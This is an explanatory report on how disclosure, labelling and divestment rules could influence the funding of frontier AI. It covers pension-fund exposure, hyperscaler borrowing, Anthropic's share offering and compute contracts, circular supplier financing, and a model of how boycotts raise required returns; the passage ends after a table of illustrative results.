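# Disclosure, labelling and divestment rules for investment in frontier AI

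## What are disclosure, labelling and divestment rules, and who proposes them for AI?

Disclosure, labelling and divestment rules are ways of influencing companies through the people who fund them. A disclosure rule requires an organisation to tell investors or the public specified facts. A label, such as "sustainable" or "high-risk AI", marks a fund or investment that meets stated criteria. Divestment is the sale of a holding for reasons other than its expected return, and an exclusion is a standing rule against buying or financing a class of companies. Governments write some of these rules into law, while pension funds, universities and churches adopt others for themselves, often under pressure from their members. By 2022, 1,508 institutions together worth $40.43 trillion had pledged to divest from fossil fuels in some form, according to *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues,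 2024).

Most such rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them) are still proposals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors (organisations that invest their members' pooled money). It notes that the field has paid little attention to what investors can do.

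### Whom a rule binds and what it requires

A rule can bind the company that raises the money, the asset owner (such as a pension fund or university endowment) or the asset manager. *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change* (2026), a London School of Economics report, describes managers as firms that an owner contracts to run all or part of its investments. A law that binds only managers leaves owners free to invest directly, and a pension fund that adopts its own policy still has to get it into its managers' contracts.

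Rules also differ in what they require: disclosure, labelling, selling investments or not buying them. Disclosure is the mildest requirement. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must already publish a prospectus setting out its finances and risks, and the AI Disclosures Project, a research programme, wants AI companies to disclose more. Investors could also be required to disclose what they own. The non-profit Equable Institute estimates that American state and local pension funds hold between $578.1 billion and $706.6 billion of AI-related shares, or 9 to 11 per cent of their assets, according to UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*. The institute's director has urged the funds to publish their exposure.

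Labels steer money towards whatever their criteria measure. In November 2023, funds with an outright environmental, social and governance objective were invested more heavily in technology than in any other sector, according to Bloomberg's *‘AI Blowback’ Angst Grips ESG Fund Managers Who Bet Big on Tech*. Their managers had bought big technology companies as low-carbon investments with high returns, and ended up holding the leading developers of AI.

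Exclusions are the strictest measure. In 2021 KLP, Norway's largest pension fund, sold its holdings in 14 companies involved in nuclear missiles and other weapons and ruled out further business with them (AP 2021). A ban of this general kind is law in the US, where the outbound investment rule forbids some American investments in Chinese AI companies.

### Which money a rule touches: one pension fund, three holdings

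A teachers' pension fund with $10 billion might keep $6 billion in an index fund, $500 million in a venture fund and $3.5 billion in corporate bonds.

An index fund buys every company on a published list, usually in proportion to market value. The teachers therefore own shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which are hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres). These shares trade in the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares with each other and the company receives nothing. If the teachers' fund sells $50 million of Microsoft shares, another investor pays the $50 million and Microsoft's bank balance doesn't change. The teachers' fund also can't easily drop one company from an index fund it shares with other investors. It has to move its money to a different index that leaves the company out.

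The venture fund, by contrast, buys new shares in young private companies, so when an AI developer raises funding, the teachers' money goes to the developer. This is the primary market, where a company sells new shares or debt and receives the money itself. The pension fund usually commits its money for years and leaves the choice of companies to the venture fund's manager, so any exclusion has to go into the contract beforehand.

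Bonds, which are tradable loans, belong to both markets. A cloud company that issues bonds to build a data centre gets the cash on the day of issue and nothing from later trades in those bonds. But when the bonds fall due, a company that still needs the money must borrow again, and the teachers can refuse to buy the new bonds.

A refusal to lend hurts the company if it raises the company's cost of capital, the return investors demand for funding it. The company goes ahead with a project only if it expects to earn more than that. Suppose the cloud company can borrow at 6 per cent and builds a new data centre because it expects to earn 7 per cent. If so many lenders refuse that the remaining ones ask for 8 per cent, the data centre is no longer profitable and the company shelves it. If only the teachers refuse and other lenders still offer 6 per cent, the company builds it anyway. Sales of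 existing shares can affect this decision only indirectly, by lowering the share price so that the company has to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount the next time it issues shares.

The fund can also stay invested and press for change through votes, proposals, letters and meetings, which is called engagement. Its shares carry votes, though the index fund's manager normally casts them. Bondholders have no vote, but they can negotiate terms before they lend.

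New York City's pension funds were in much this position in October 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Reuters' *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* put the funds' exposure at $7 million, about 0.002% of the $330 billion they manage, held through private equity funds, which invest in companies off the stock exchange. But the city tracks the Russell 3000 index, and a spokesperson for its comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the funds, said in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* that the funds would automatically become long-term investors once Anthropic joined the index. Levine asked the company to pause the listing until it had dealt with its safety problems.

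### Three ways a rule could work

Divestment can affect a company most directly by raising its cost of capital. This works only if enough money leaves the market where the company raises funds and other investors do not replace it on the same terms.

Investors may also be funding dangerous work because they misjudge it, and a disclosure rule would then let them correct the price. This works only for facts that affect returns. If a system endangers strangers and the company will never pay for the damage, a well-informed investor who cares only about profit has no reason to sell.

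Divestment can stigmatise an industry even if it has no effect on the industry's finances. When respected institutions publicly sell an industry's shares, they mark it as disreputable, which makes it easier for politicians to regulate. Kemp and colleagues give this effect the most weight. They judge that campaigns against tobacco, gambling and arms companies did negligible financial damage because they concentrated on listed shares. But they credit the campaigns with helping to bring about taxes and advertising limits on tobacco, and the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. It is hard to say how much the investor campaigns contributed, since political and diplomatic campaigns were pursuing the same aims at the same time.

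### The argument from catastrophic risk

*Financing Our Final Hour* grew out of the fossil fuel divestment movement. One of its five authors, Ellen Quigley, advises the University of Cambridge's finance chief on responsible investment. Its premise is that a small number of investor-owned companies produce much of the world's catastrophic risk. For example, fewer than 30 private companies underpin nuclear weapons systems, and 39 of the 72 projects then working towards human-level machine intelligence were based in companies.

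Kemp and colleagues give six motives, based on different premises, for investors to care about the harm their investments may do. The ethical motive needs only the claim that it is wrong to support or profit from grave harm. The legal motive is that trustees may weigh such harm and sometimes must. The usual objection is that trustees have a fiduciary duty to act in the interest of the people whose money they manage, which many trustees take to mean maximising returns. Legal scholars in several countries dispute that reading. Another answer to the objection, from the profit motive, is that excluding shares may cost little. Trinks and colleagues compared performance with and without fossil fuel shares from 1927 to 2016 and found it similar. However, investors who kept their tobacco shares may have done better than those who sold.

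Another motive is risk avoidance, which means selling before regulation or scandal lowers the share price. This requires the investor to foresee the fall before the market does, and selling can't protect anyone from a global catastrophe. The last two motives rest on this second point. Universities and churches that intend to exist indefinitely have reason not to finance the end of the society they depend on. And a "universal owner", an investor so large and diversified that it holds a slice of the whole economy, will bear the damage one company does as losses elsewhere in its portfolio. Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance* justifies the British pension fund's work on AI in these terms. But universal ownership is a better argument for changing a company than for selling its shares, because a fund that has sold its Microsoft shares still owns everything else that a disaster would damage.

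Kemp and colleagues sort the available tactics into six, running from the least to the most confrontational.

| Tactic | What the investor does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Votes a sizeable holding and files resolutions | The company could give up the activity and survive |
| Protest | Speaks at annual meetings, lobbies executives or sues, even with a single share | The company is able to change |
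| Request | Asks governments to regulate | The industry is too weak to block regulation, or investors are strong enough to overcome it |
| Divest | Freezes, cuts or sells the holding | The company cannot or will not change |
| Reinvest | Funds alternatives that reduce the risk | The company did not change, or as standing practice |
| Acquest | Buys all or part of the company to alter or close the business | Other tactics have failed and the investor can afford it |

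They expect campaigns to succeed where there is a clear villain, a "hero" to fund instead, an organised campaign, and leverage, which is greatest in the primary market. They rate climate change high on villain, hero and leverage, and it already has a campaign. They rate advanced AI "mixed" for both villain and hero, "medium" for leverage and "no" for a campaign. The difficulty is that the same company may be both hero and villain, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the most capable systems and also do safety research.

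For such dual-use technology, which can be used for good or harm, they recommend a seventh tactic, which they also call engagement. Investors would draw up watchlists of companies that might build harmful systems and of customers that might misuse them. They would then agree guidelines with the companies, which would publish contracts in areas of concern, blacklist some partners and discuss dual use at board meetings. Companies that followed the guidelines would count as safe investments, which amounts to a label, and the rest would face escalation.

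This conflicts with another part of the chapter, where Kemp and colleagues see little hope of changing a company whose business model is built on the risky activity, and advise investors to move on to divestment. Amazon could remain a very large company if it stopped training frontier models, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not. By that test, engagement looks least promising with the developers that do little besides frontier AI.

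### The argument from market failure

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) starts from the problem that the people who buy, insure and finance AI cannot tell how risky it is. It treats this problem, which is unrelated to stigma, as a market failure. It also assumes that AI risk is also business risk, so those exposed to it will pay to reduce it, and that standard measures would let non-experts compare companies.

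Four kinds of outsider would then govern AI developers. Insurers would charge careless developers more, and auditors would check what companies claim. Large buyers would write safety conditions into contracts, much as the US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, already shapes its suppliers' products. Investors would ask harder questions in due diligence, the checks made before a purchase. All four need comparable facts, so the scheme depends on standardised disclosure. One suggested disclosure is a quarterly statement of spending on compute (the chips, data centres and processing time behind AI systems), split between the stages of training, safety work and running the finished models.

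A small model shows how disclosure is supposed to affect investment. The value an investor puts on a project is

$$\mathrm{RAV} = E(X) - \lambda\,\sigma(X)$$

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) the spread of possible returns and λ the investor's aversion to risk. Missing information distorts λ:

$$\lambda(I) = \lambda_0\,e^{sI}$$

Here I is the gap between what the company knows and what investors know, λ₀ is the aversion investors would show with no gap, and s is the strength and direction of their reaction to the gap. Suppose the expected return is 100, the spread is 40, and λ₀ and I are both 1. Investors value the project at about 34 if s is +0.5, because the gap makes them more cautious, and at about 76 if s is −0.5, because it makes them less cautious. Full disclosure closes the gap and brings both figures to 60.

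So the same rule increases investment in a project when investors had been too fearful and reduces it when they had been too eager. The model does not determine which is the case. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest that λ is low during hype, which would mean disclosure reduces investment, but they also say disclosure will remove the uncertainty holding back AI adoption, which would mean it increases investment. E(X) covers private returns, so it includes harm to outsiders only if someone adds it, or if fines, lawsuits and lost customers turn it into a loss for the company.

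Their example of due diligence in practice is BP, which lost $105 billion of market value after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and then, under pressure from investors, disclosed more and tightened its safety procedures. Because all of this came after the spill, the example is weak support for a scheme meant to prevent catastrophes.

They also estimate that directing 1 per cent of the money in hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds to encourage responsible AI would provide about $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. They admit that the two sums are not comparable. A grant pays for safety research, whereas the $330 billion could consist largely of shares in AI companies with good disclosure scores. They also worry about safety-washing, which means presenting work as AI safety when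 it mainly advances capability or does little for safety. They blame inconsistent measures for the same problem in environmental funds and hope that standardisation will prevent it in AI investment. They would set lighter duties for start-ups because compliance costs could wipe out their margins.

### Does anyone require divestment from frontier AI?

As of autumn 2026, no government or large fund is known to have required the sale of frontier AI holdings on safety grounds. This finding is limited because it is based on news coverage and some investors' published policies. An exception could come from the ethics council that advises Norway's sovereign wealth fund, bills in US state legislatures or the demands of campaign groups.

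Regulators and funds have taken milder steps or acted for different reasons. In October 2026 Britain's pensions regulator told trustees to estimate how their whole portfolio, including property and energy, would fare if AI disappointed. The guidance is not an automatic order to sell, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا تطالب بفحص محافظ التقاعد الاستثمارية* (2026), and the regulator is concerned about pensioners' losses rather than dangerous systems. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from the American shareholder-activism group Majority Action, found no mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds. The investors it singles out as pioneers use votes and meetings. One of them, Railpen, will consider voting against the responsible director where AI has done egregious social harm under poor governance.

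The closest example to a divestment from frontier AI is a Dutch pension fund's sale of its Palantir holdings, which NL Times' *Dutch pension fund divests from Palantir citing social responsibility* reported in April 2026. Palantir is an American data-analysis company that does not build frontier models. Concern about military use also prompted the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, which found that at least 182 pension funds were invested in companies developing high-risk AI. The 32 developers it examined include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

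Some large funds have been cutting their American technology exposure as part of ordinary portfolio management, regardless of companies' safety records. The British fund People's Pension cut US shares from 53 to 49 per cent of its main global share portfolio in 2026, according to Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*, which relays a Financial Times survey. The funds in that survey say they object to high prices and to having so much invested in a few companies, not to AI itself.

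## Who pays for frontier AI, and would such rules concentrate that funding further?

The profits of a few very large companies pay for most of the compute behind frontier AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) to total $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Only part of that is for frontier AI, because Amazon also builds warehouses and all four use their data centres for older work such as storing files and choosing advertisements. Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from these companies and from smaller cloud firms, and pay for it with money from customers, investors and lenders.

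### Profits and loans

A company can pay for a data centre out of its own business as long as its operating cash flow, the cash that business brings in, exceeds its capital expenditure. The difference is its free cash flow, and Amazon's has turned negative. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion and it spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, according to 熊's *亞馬遜AI資本開支年飆82%！ Q3自由現金流轉負 盤後曾瀉逾一成* (2026). Its operating cash flow could cover 80 per cent of that spending.

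The same calculation for the third quarter alone, using figures from 央广网's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), gives about 82 per cent for Alphabet and 94 per cent for Meta. Microsoft covered its whole bill with $18.6 billion left over. The credit-rating agency S&P expects these four, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

Bonds cover much of the shortfall. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold more than $370.7 billion of them between January and 4 November 2026. That was about a fifth of all US investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) sold in the period. The rating agency Fitch gives a lower total, $277 billion to 11 November, but also finds a sudden rise. The five companies sold less than $50 billion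 a year until 2024 and about $108 billion in 2025, according to the Fitch figures in Aktiencheck's *KI-Anleihen* (2026).

Goldman Sachs expects bonds to fund 35 per cent of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2027, roughly the same share as in 2026. The rest would come from profits, savings and share sales. The companies borrow more than their cash shortfall because they also pay dividends, buy back shares and invest in other companies.

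Counts that include riskier borrowers are higher. Companies worldwide issued $599 billion of AI-related debt between January and late November 2026, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses a different definition and had counted more than $680 billion by October.

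Lenders have begun to charge AI-linked companies for the risk. In September these companies paid about 1.15 percentage points more than the government to borrow, while financially sound companies in the broad market paid 0.78 points more, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Aktiencheck's *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026). Meta's borrowing cost rose faster. In November it sold 30-year bonds at 2.2 points above the government's rate, about 0.9 points more than on a comparable bond in April. Yet over the year Meta raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $115–135 billion to $135–145 billion. Meta might have planned to build even more at the old rate, but an increase of nearly a percentage point did not stop the expansion. A boycott by lenders would probably have to raise Meta's borrowing cost by more than that to stop it.

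Some loans bypass the bond market. In October a group of banks and investors arranged $63 billion to buy AI chips and network equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). This is a form of private credit, in which investors arrange loans directly with a borrower. A pension fund with money in a private credit fund could be financing Anthropic's chips without owning any Anthropic shares or bonds. The Bank of England warns that such structures can make it hard to see who bears the risk. It puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including contracts that do not count as debt.

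### Shares in the laboratories

Until late 2026 the leading laboratories sold their shares privately. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026), an anonymous news site. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May. These three rounds total $217 billion.

Only some of this came from venture funds. The investment firm Coatue and GIC, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) from Singapore, led Anthropic's February round. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the round also included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had promised three months earlier. Some of the apparent venture funding therefore came from suppliers.

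Public offerings then became a second large source of funding. SpaceX, the rocket company that also rents AI data centres to other developers, raised $75 billion in June. In November Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each. Together with a private sale to seven technology companies, the total came to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, the founders' sales were worth about $2 billion, and the rest was new money for the company.

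The private sale was worth $26 billion, nearly a quarter of the total. According to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*, Google and Nvidia agreed to invest $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million. Most of them supply Anthropic with chips or cloud computing, directly or through another supplier.

### How much of the stock market is AI?

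Large companies linked to AI make up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, according to Financial Times research cited by Lider. The figure comes without a definition of "linked to AI". The group includes Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, but counting only companies that train frontier models would exclude Nvidia's chip business and give a lower figure. US shares make up about 64 per cent of the MSCI ACWI, an index of shares from around the world. If AI-linked companies have a similar weight in the US part of that index, they account for roughly a fifth of the whole.

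When a share price rises, an index fund's existing holding grows with it, and the fund does not have to buy anything. Dan Mikulskis, investment chief of People's Pension, therefore overstates the effect when he describes a closed circle in which rising prices increase a company's weight in the index and force index funds to put more money into it. Only new contributions follow the new weights, so a saver who puts $100 into an S&P 500 fund now buys more than $33 of AI-linked shares. That money goes to other shareholders unless a company is selling new shares.

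### Which rules could reach which money?

The amounts in this table overlap, so they cannot be added up. For example, hyperscalers use borrowed money for capital expenditure, and suppliers invest in private funding rounds.

| Source of money | Size in 2026 | Main providers | Disclosure | Label | Divestment or exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own profits | About two-thirds of $720–740 billion, together with savings and share sales | Their customers | Could show how much goes to frontier AI | Little effect, since no investor decides | Cannot reach it directly |
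| Bonds and private credit | $599 billion to late November | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds, banks | Strong for public bonds, weak for private loans | Could steer labelled bond funds | Works when a company issues or renews debt |
| Venture and sovereign funds | $217 billion in three rounds | Investment firms, state funds, some suppliers | Weak while a company stays private | Could steer pension money in venture funds | Must be in the fund's contract beforehand; state funds decide for themselves |
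| Chip and cloud suppliers | $26 billion in one Anthropic sale | Google, Nvidia, AMD and others | Could reveal contracts on both sides | Little effect | Only through the suppliers' own investors |
| Public share offerings | $75 billion for SpaceX, about $79 billion for Anthropic without the suppliers | Asset managers, hedge funds, individuals | Strong, through the prospectus | Could keep labelled funds from buying | Works at the offering, only indirectly afterwards |

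Disclosure can reach more of this money than exclusions can, but it changes the amount only if someone acts on the information.

### A supplier that funds its own customer

Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers far more than it has raised. In its prospectus, it reported $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter, though its revenue has been growing very fast. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The money from its November offering brought the total to about a quarter of its commitments.

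An earlier version of the prospectus put the total at more than $800 billion, with some contracts running until 2045. It included a $161 billion deal involving Broadcom and more than $20 billion for AMD systems, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available (Hindustan Times, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about the prospectus on his blog thezvi, cites $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, all of which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage".

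Anthropic has promised to pay Google $111 billion for cloud computing. Google has agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic says it will spend some of the proceeds on compute. Some of Google's $10 billion can therefore return to Google as cloud revenue. Google can also point to the $111 billion contract when it raises money for more data centres. If investors then value Anthropic more highly, Google's shares in it also gain value.

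This is circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money that the customer spends with the supplier. It makes sales look like evidence of outside demand when the seller has partly paid for them. It also means that if Anthropic fails, Google loses both the value of its shares and a large customer. But the $10 billion is only 9 per cent of the contract, so Anthropic has to find the other $101 billion elsewhere. In an earlier deal, from November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Microsoft's investment could cover a larger share of the purchases, up to 17 per cent.

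Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, studied early versions of these deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By then Microsoft had publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The partnerships required the developers to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff call this "circular spending" and suggest that it may be one way for cloud companies to limit their potential losses.

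The cloud companies also received shares, rights to some of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, exclusivity or a right to advise on decisions. The staff warned that such partnerships could limit other developers' access to compute and make it costly for a laboratory to change supplier. An employee of one cloud company had complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. The evidence covers only three partnerships and company documents up to September 2024, and the staff state that the report is not a formal legal or economic analysis. Two of the commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

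The commitments also limit what investors can achieve quickly. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, so it would still owe the payments if investors refused it money. Its suppliers would still have a reason to build the data centres unless they thought Anthropic would default. A refusal would mainly affect contracts Anthropic has not yet signed.

### Who would replace investors that leave?

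Exclusions would probably concentrate the funding of compute further, because they would do less harm to companies that need less outside money. Suppose exclusions raise the interest rate on new AI loans by 2 percentage points, and two companies each build a $10 billion data centre. A hyperscaler that uses $8 billion of its own cash and borrows $2 billion pays an extra $40 million a year in interest. A young cloud company that borrows the whole sum pays an extra $200 million. The hyperscaler doesn't have to persuade a lender to supply the other $8 billion, although its shareholders could demand that cash back or expect a higher return on it.

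Investors' financial worries have already affected some companies more than others. In October, insurance against a default by Oracle, which is smaller and more indebted than the largest hyperscalers, cost a record 3.25 per cent of the insured debt a year. Prices for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also reached records but stayed far lower. A broker quoted by NDTV said that two smaller cloud companies, Firmus and Nscale, had to abandon or scale back their share offerings. These investors were worried about returns rather than catastrophe, but an exclusion would put pressure on the same kinds of company.

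The largest companies are more exposed to pressure from lenders than they were two years ago. When they could pay for everything from profits, lenders had almost no influence over them. A boycott of new bonds could now affect up to about a third of their capital expenditure, but only if it were very broad. Investors ordered more bonds than these companies sold in 2026, so other buyers could replace a few absent pension funds at little extra cost.

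Suppliers are especially likely to replace investors in the laboratories, because they can pay partly in kind. If a chip or cloud company buys $10 billion of a laboratory's shares and gets the whole sum back as payment for compute that costs it $6 billion to provide, the shares have cost it $6 billion. A pension fund would have to pay the full $10 billion for the same stake. The supplier has this advantage only if it could not have sold the compute to someone else, but in 2026 compute was scarce enough that late deliveries from outside providers held back Microsoft's spending. The advantage would be greatest in a slump, when suppliers would have spare capacity and other investors would be leaving.

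Sovereign wealth funds could fill part of the gap too. In 2025 Anthropic first discussed raising $5 billion, then aimed for $10 billion and took $13 billion because so many investors wanted to take part, according to Euro2day's *Anthropic* (2025). The investors included GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier expressed concern about taking money from authoritarian states, but he told employees in a memo that the company needed capital from the Middle East. If Western pension funds had refused to finance that round, Anthropic could probably have raised the money anyway, with a larger share from states whose citizens have little say over the investment. No large group of investors has tested this by refusing.

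More concentrated funding would not necessarily give the new investors more votes. The $26 billion of shares that Anthropic's suppliers agreed to buy carry no votes while they remain in a special class, and a single founders' share controls 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters. Suppliers have influence through their contracts instead. A laboratory that has designed its software around one supplier's chips and owes that supplier $100 billion cannot easily switch to another, even if the supplier has no seat on its board.

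### Would compliance costs favour large companies?

A disclosure rule can concentrate an industry even if no investor leaves, because much of the cost of complying does not rise in proportion to a company's size. If lawyers and auditors cost $2 million a year, a start-up with a budget of $10 million spends a fifth of it on compliance. For Alphabet, the same bill is 0.001 per cent of its planned capital expenditure.

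The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers a partial test. It restricts how organisations use personal data and imposes duties on companies of every size. In the working paper *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the regulation took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6 per cent and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 per cent.

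The comparison can separate the law's effect from a worldwide change in venture investment, which would have affected both places. But it covers only a few months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce it. If some investors moved money from Europe to America, the gap would also be larger than Europe's loss.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook.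 The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

GDPR is a poor guide to what disclosure would cost frontier developers themselves. Any company that can spend billions on compute can afford the lawyers, and a government can exempt smaller companies by setting a training-compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used to train a model. A duty to tell investors about a contract also doesn't restrict a company's products the way GDPR restricts the use of data.

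The study of websites is more relevant to investors. The websites cut the number of suppliers they used and kept the best known. A pension fund that had to check the safety record of every AI company it invested in might do the same, because it is cheaper to examine five hyperscalers than fifty start-ups. Exempting small companies from reporting would not remove this incentive if their investors still had to collect the information themselves. Some of the start-ups that lost investment could be testing models or selling safety tools. A simple common form, or public funding for the checks, would reduce the problem.

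### The case for publishing compute contracts

Disclosure could also make the market less concentrated. Press releases and news reports left gaps in what the FTC's staff knew about the partnerships, so they had to use a legal power to demand answers. The Commission ordered the study in January 2024 and published the results a year later, with many details removed to protect the companies' secrets. Anthropic's prospectus, by contrast, gave everyone the main sums for each supplier at the same time.

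Anthropic published those figures because it wanted to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its listing, probably until 2027, and can wait because it raises enough money privately. A disclosure duty that begins only when a company lists therefore misses private laboratories of the same size. A government could cover them too by requiring any developer, listed or private, that spends more than a set amount on compute to report its contracts.

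Competition authorities could use the reports to see how much of the available compute a few customers have reserved, and for how long. Lenders could see how much a borrower depends on one customer. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, and their lenders need to know what happens to that income if Anthropic cannot pay. A new laboratory could find out when capacity will become free and which exclusivity terms it might have to accept. This information should help outsiders compete or lend on fairer terms, although none of these sources measures the effect.

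If compute contracts were published in full, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could see one another's prices. With so few sellers, each would find it easier to avoid undercutting the others, and developers would pay more for compute. Rivals could also learn a developer's plans from its contracts. Regulators could therefore receive the full contracts in confidence and publish only the total sums, end dates, exclusivity terms and any investment the supplier has made in the developer.

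The largest cloud companies already have much of the information that such a rule would give to others. In an internal document quoted by the FTC, one of them called what it learned from its partner a "multi-year crystal ball" into future needs for AI infrastructure. Smaller cloud companies and new laboratories have no such partner, so they have more to gain from publication.

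## How could refusing to hold a company's shares change what it does?

Selling existing shares takes no cash from a company, so it can affect the company's behaviour only by changing who owns the shares or what price they sell for. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) expect no benefit from the change of owner, because a fund that sells out of concern about harm will usually sell to someone who cares less, and the buyer gets the voting rights.

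Research on polluters supports that worry. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) suggest that fossil fuel companies may pollute more after green investors divest than if those investors had kept their shares. They found no sign that green owners filed more proposals or voted against more directors, so managers may simply adjust to what their shareholders seem to want.

The remaining way that refusing a company's shares could change what it does is through the share price. If some investors refuse the shares, others have to own more of them, and they will do so only at a price low enough to give them a higher return.

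### The return the other investors demand

Suppose the stock market contains two assets, the target (for example, all AI-linked shares) and everything else. Investors want high expected returns and dislike risk. Those who refuse to hold the target own a fraction φ of all wealth, so the others, who own the remaining 1 − φ, must hold all of the target.

Before the boycott, every investor keeps a share w of their wealth in the target company, where w is the company's share of the whole market. If investors holding a fraction φ of all wealth then refuse its shares, the remaining investors must keep w/(1 − φ) of their wealth in it. For example, if the company is 5 per cent of the market and investors with a tenth of all wealth refuse its shares, the share of wealth the others keep in it rises from 5 to about 5.6 per cent.

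Investors who buy the target's shares from the boycotters already bear much of the risk that comes with them, because the target tends to rise and fall with other shares. They can offset this part of the risk by selling some of their other shares to the boycotters, who need to reinvest the money from their sale. In the model, the two groups want to trade exactly the same amount, so the price of the other shares doesn't change.

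The willing investors can't offset the target's own risk, which is σ²(1 − ρ²). Here σ is the target's volatility, the typical size of its yearly swings, and ρ is its correlation with the rest of the market. A correlation of 1 means that the two always move together, which would leave the target with no risk of its own. For bearing this risk, investors demand an extra return equal to their risk aversion γ, times the risk, times the share of their wealth exposed to it:

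$$\text{before: } \gamma\,\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\,w \qquad\quad \text{after: } \gamma\,\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{w}{1-\varphi}$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the rise in the target's required return:

$$\Delta r = \gamma \, w \, \sigma^2 (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

The rise is larger when investors are more averse to risk (γ), when they have more of the target's shares to absorb (w), when the target's returns vary more (σ²) and when other shares are a poor substitute for it (1 − ρ²). The last term, φ/(1 − φ), is the ratio of the wealth of investors who refuse the shares to the wealth of those who don't. It is one-ninth when refusers hold a tenth of all wealth and 1 when they hold half.

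### A small sector, all of AI and one laboratory

The table applies the formula to three targets, assuming that investors with a tenth of all wealth refuse to hold each one and that risk aversion, γ, is 2.5. That is roughly the level needed to explain why shares have returned about 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Target | Share of market (w) | Volatility (σ) | Correlation (ρ) | Rise in required return |
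|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small sector | 5% | 25% | 0.7 | 0.04 percentage points |
| All AI-linked shares | 35% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.3 percentage points |
| One AI laboratory | 1% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.04 percentage points |

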